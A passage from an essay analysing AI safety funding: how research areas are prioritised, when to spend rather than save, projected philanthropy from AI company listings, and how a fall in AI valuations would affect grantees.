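| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find and fix their weaknesses | 5 | 4 | 0 |
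| Studying deception and other sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Making models' inner workings easier to understand | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting behaviour from general principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two worries shaped the list, and Open Philanthropy hoped to fund work on both. The first is that AI agents at about human level will develop goals that conflict with their users' goals. The second is that the techniques for controlling such agents will stop working on systems far more capable than people.

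It also said that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators already knew, and wasn't a ranking of the most important research. It makes sense to fund what you can judge, but this could give the whole portfolio a common weakness if the evaluators know these areas because they share a view of how AI will develop.

The hardest choice concerns "new moonshots" for aligning systems that are much more capable than people. Open Philanthropy wrote that the approaches under discussion might all be insufficient for such systems. A new approach would be most valuable in that case, but Open Philanthropy still held moonshot proposals to the high bar. Perhaps most of these proposals are poor, or evaluators can't tell which ones are good. In either case, a funder could set aside a small sum for moonshots so they don't have to compete with safer work.

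The Alignment Project, by contrast, used five scoring criteria, such as feasibility and innovation, that all apply to a project by itself. None covers what the project adds to the others. The awards are still varied, perhaps because the moderation board aimed for variety or because a wide range of people applied.

A funder that chooses research areas in advance can avoid funding the same idea many times, but it may miss ideas outside those areas. Open Philanthropy said it would fund some work outside its 21 areas, with lower priority. An open competition can find such ideas, but because it scores each project separately, it can also choose ten excellent projects that all depend on one assumption. A sensible compromise is to score the projects first and then check the provisional winners for shared assumptions.

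The check should include projects that other funders already support. If Coefficient Giving pays for a team like those in the detector example, a second team adds only 12 percentage points, whichever funder pays for it.

### Spending now or later

A fixed budget can cover several years, so a funder also has to decide how much to save. Saved money earns interest, and the funder may know more next year about which research works. But research funded later may arrive too late to matter, and other donors may already have paid for the best projects.

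Suppose £1 million spent today does £2 million of good. If the funder waits a year, the money grows by 7%, but new donors take some of the best projects, so each pound does only £1.80 of good. The value of waiting also depends on how soon the funder thinks it will be too late. An even chance of running out of time within ten years amounts to a risk of about 7% a year, rising to about 21% a year if the period is three years.

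| | Even chance within ten years | Even chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by £1 million if saved for a year | £1.80 million | £1.53 million |
| Extra value per pound needed from learning to justify waiting | 11% | 31% |

A year of new results could plausibly improve a funder's choices by 11%. An improvement of 31% seems much less likely, so a funder that believes the short forecast should usually spend now.

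The political theorist Rob Reich makes a related argument in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation with Berger. Some leaders of AI companies expect a world of abundance within ten or twenty years. If they are right, he says, fewer causes will need charity by then, which makes the case for giving now much stronger. Reich, a critic of large-scale philanthropy, is asking whether newly rich AI employees will act on what they say they believe.

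Some donors own shares in AI companies and expect them to multiply in value, which is a reason to delay giving. But the shares are likely to rise most if AI advances very quickly, which would leave donors less time to use the money.

Spending quickly also requires enough grantmakers. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. If they had to give away $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy because there are so few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which is trying to recruit grantmakers. There may also be too few good projects. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it looked for what it was missing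 and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

A funder who rushes will choose less well, but rushing can still be better than waiting. Under the three-year forecast, a rushed grant that does £1.60 of good per pound is slightly better than saving the money.

*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025. Smith reported in September that it was on track to direct $2 billion in 2026.

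The calculation assumed that new donors will arrive. If they don't, and existing ones cut back, good projects will go unfunded and a saved pound might do £2.50 of good next year. The funder should still spend now if the chance of new money arriving is at least 21% on the three-year forecast, or at least 71% on the ten-year forecast.

### The projected $40 billion a year

Berger, drawing on a model by Ransohoff, told Smith that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimated that if Anthropic and OpenAI went public, this would create about $370 billion of charitable assets. If the owners spend 10% of that each year, they will give away $37 billion annually. The largest part of the $370 billion is the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, which she valued at about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven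 founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

This projection covers all causes, including global health and farm animals, so AI safety will get only part of the money. Americans gave a record $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). An extra $40 billion would increase that by about 6%, but it is twenty times what Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026.

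The result depends heavily on the 10%. Reich notes that even wealthy people have tended to give 1% or 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, $370 billion would yield under $6 billion. That comparison may be too harsh, because Reich's figure seems to describe giving by wealthy people in general, and people can't take back money they have already put in a foundation. American private foundations must pay out 5% a year, which would come to $18.5 billion. Much of the money could also go into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but don't have to pay charities by any particular date. Berger thinks these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich replies that, despite this average, some donors leave their money there for a lifetime.

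The projection could also be too low. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* gives Ransohoff's range as $37 billion to $100 billion a year. In the conversation with Reich, Berger said that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than his single figure suggests, because it depends on the value of two volatile companies. He told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient Giving might become.

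### What happened to the listings

Both companies were expected to list in 2026, but by early December only Anthropic had done so. On 12 September, nine days after Smith published the interview, Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that OpenAI would wait. Altman, its chief executive, called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public and gave safety and alignment work as the reason, according to Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*. In November the company's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that it could be ready in 2027 but didn't give a date (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

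The delay affects the larger of the two funding sources in Ransohoff's estimate. The OpenAI Foundation can still make grants, and has committed $1 billion, but shares in an unlisted company are harder to sell.

Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share. Including private share sales to companies such as Google and Microsoft, it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares, for about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

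Anthropic's share price reached $115.10 on the first day of trading and fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). By 3 December it had closed at a record $121.04, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). If a donor had pledged a fixed number of shares, the gift would have lost 36% of its value in six days and then gained 64% in the next eight.

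### If AI valuations fall

If the assets in Ransohoff's estimate lost half their value, spending 10% of them a year would provide $18.5 billion instead of $37 billion. The loss would affect many grantees at once, just as a false assumption would affect every project that relies on it. One precedent is the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in 2022 along with the source of its money, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business.

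Having both Anthropic's and OpenAI's shareholders as donors protects a safety organisation less than it seems, because investors who lose confidence in AI will probably sell shares in both companies. After the market closed on 3 December, Anthropic's shares rose in overnight trading on news that it would join the Nasdaq 100 index. Then the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below its target, and Anthropic's shares fell to 3% below their record close. One night of trading is only weak evidence that the two companies' shares would fall together.

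A foundation can protect the grants it has already promised by selling some shares early. Suppose it owns £100 million of shares in one AI company, which are equally likely to double or halve, and it has promised £60 million over three years. If the shares halve, it will be £10 million short. If it sells £20 million of them now and keeps the cash, it will have £60 million in the bad case. The sale lowers the expected value of its assets by £5 million, from £125 million to £120 million. That seems a fair price when grantees have hired people relying on the promised money. A foundation whose shares are hard to sell can promise less instead.

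The harm a crash would do to AI safety depends on its cause. If AI progress slowed and investors gave up, safety researchers would have less money but more time. If a serious accident caused the crash, they would lose funding just when the public most wanted their help. A foundation that keeps AI shares, hoping to have more money when AI is most dangerous, is protected in the first case but not in the second.

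A donor who holds AI shares also has a conflict of interest. In an article about the expected listings, Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. This applies more to future money than to existing grants, since most of what Coefficient Giving has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, but Anthropic's employees may soon donate a great deal. A donor with most of their wealth in Anthropic could then fund a test that shows its newest model is unsafe, and lose money when the result came out and the share price fell. Selling the shares before funding the test would remove the conflict and protect the grant from a fall in the price.
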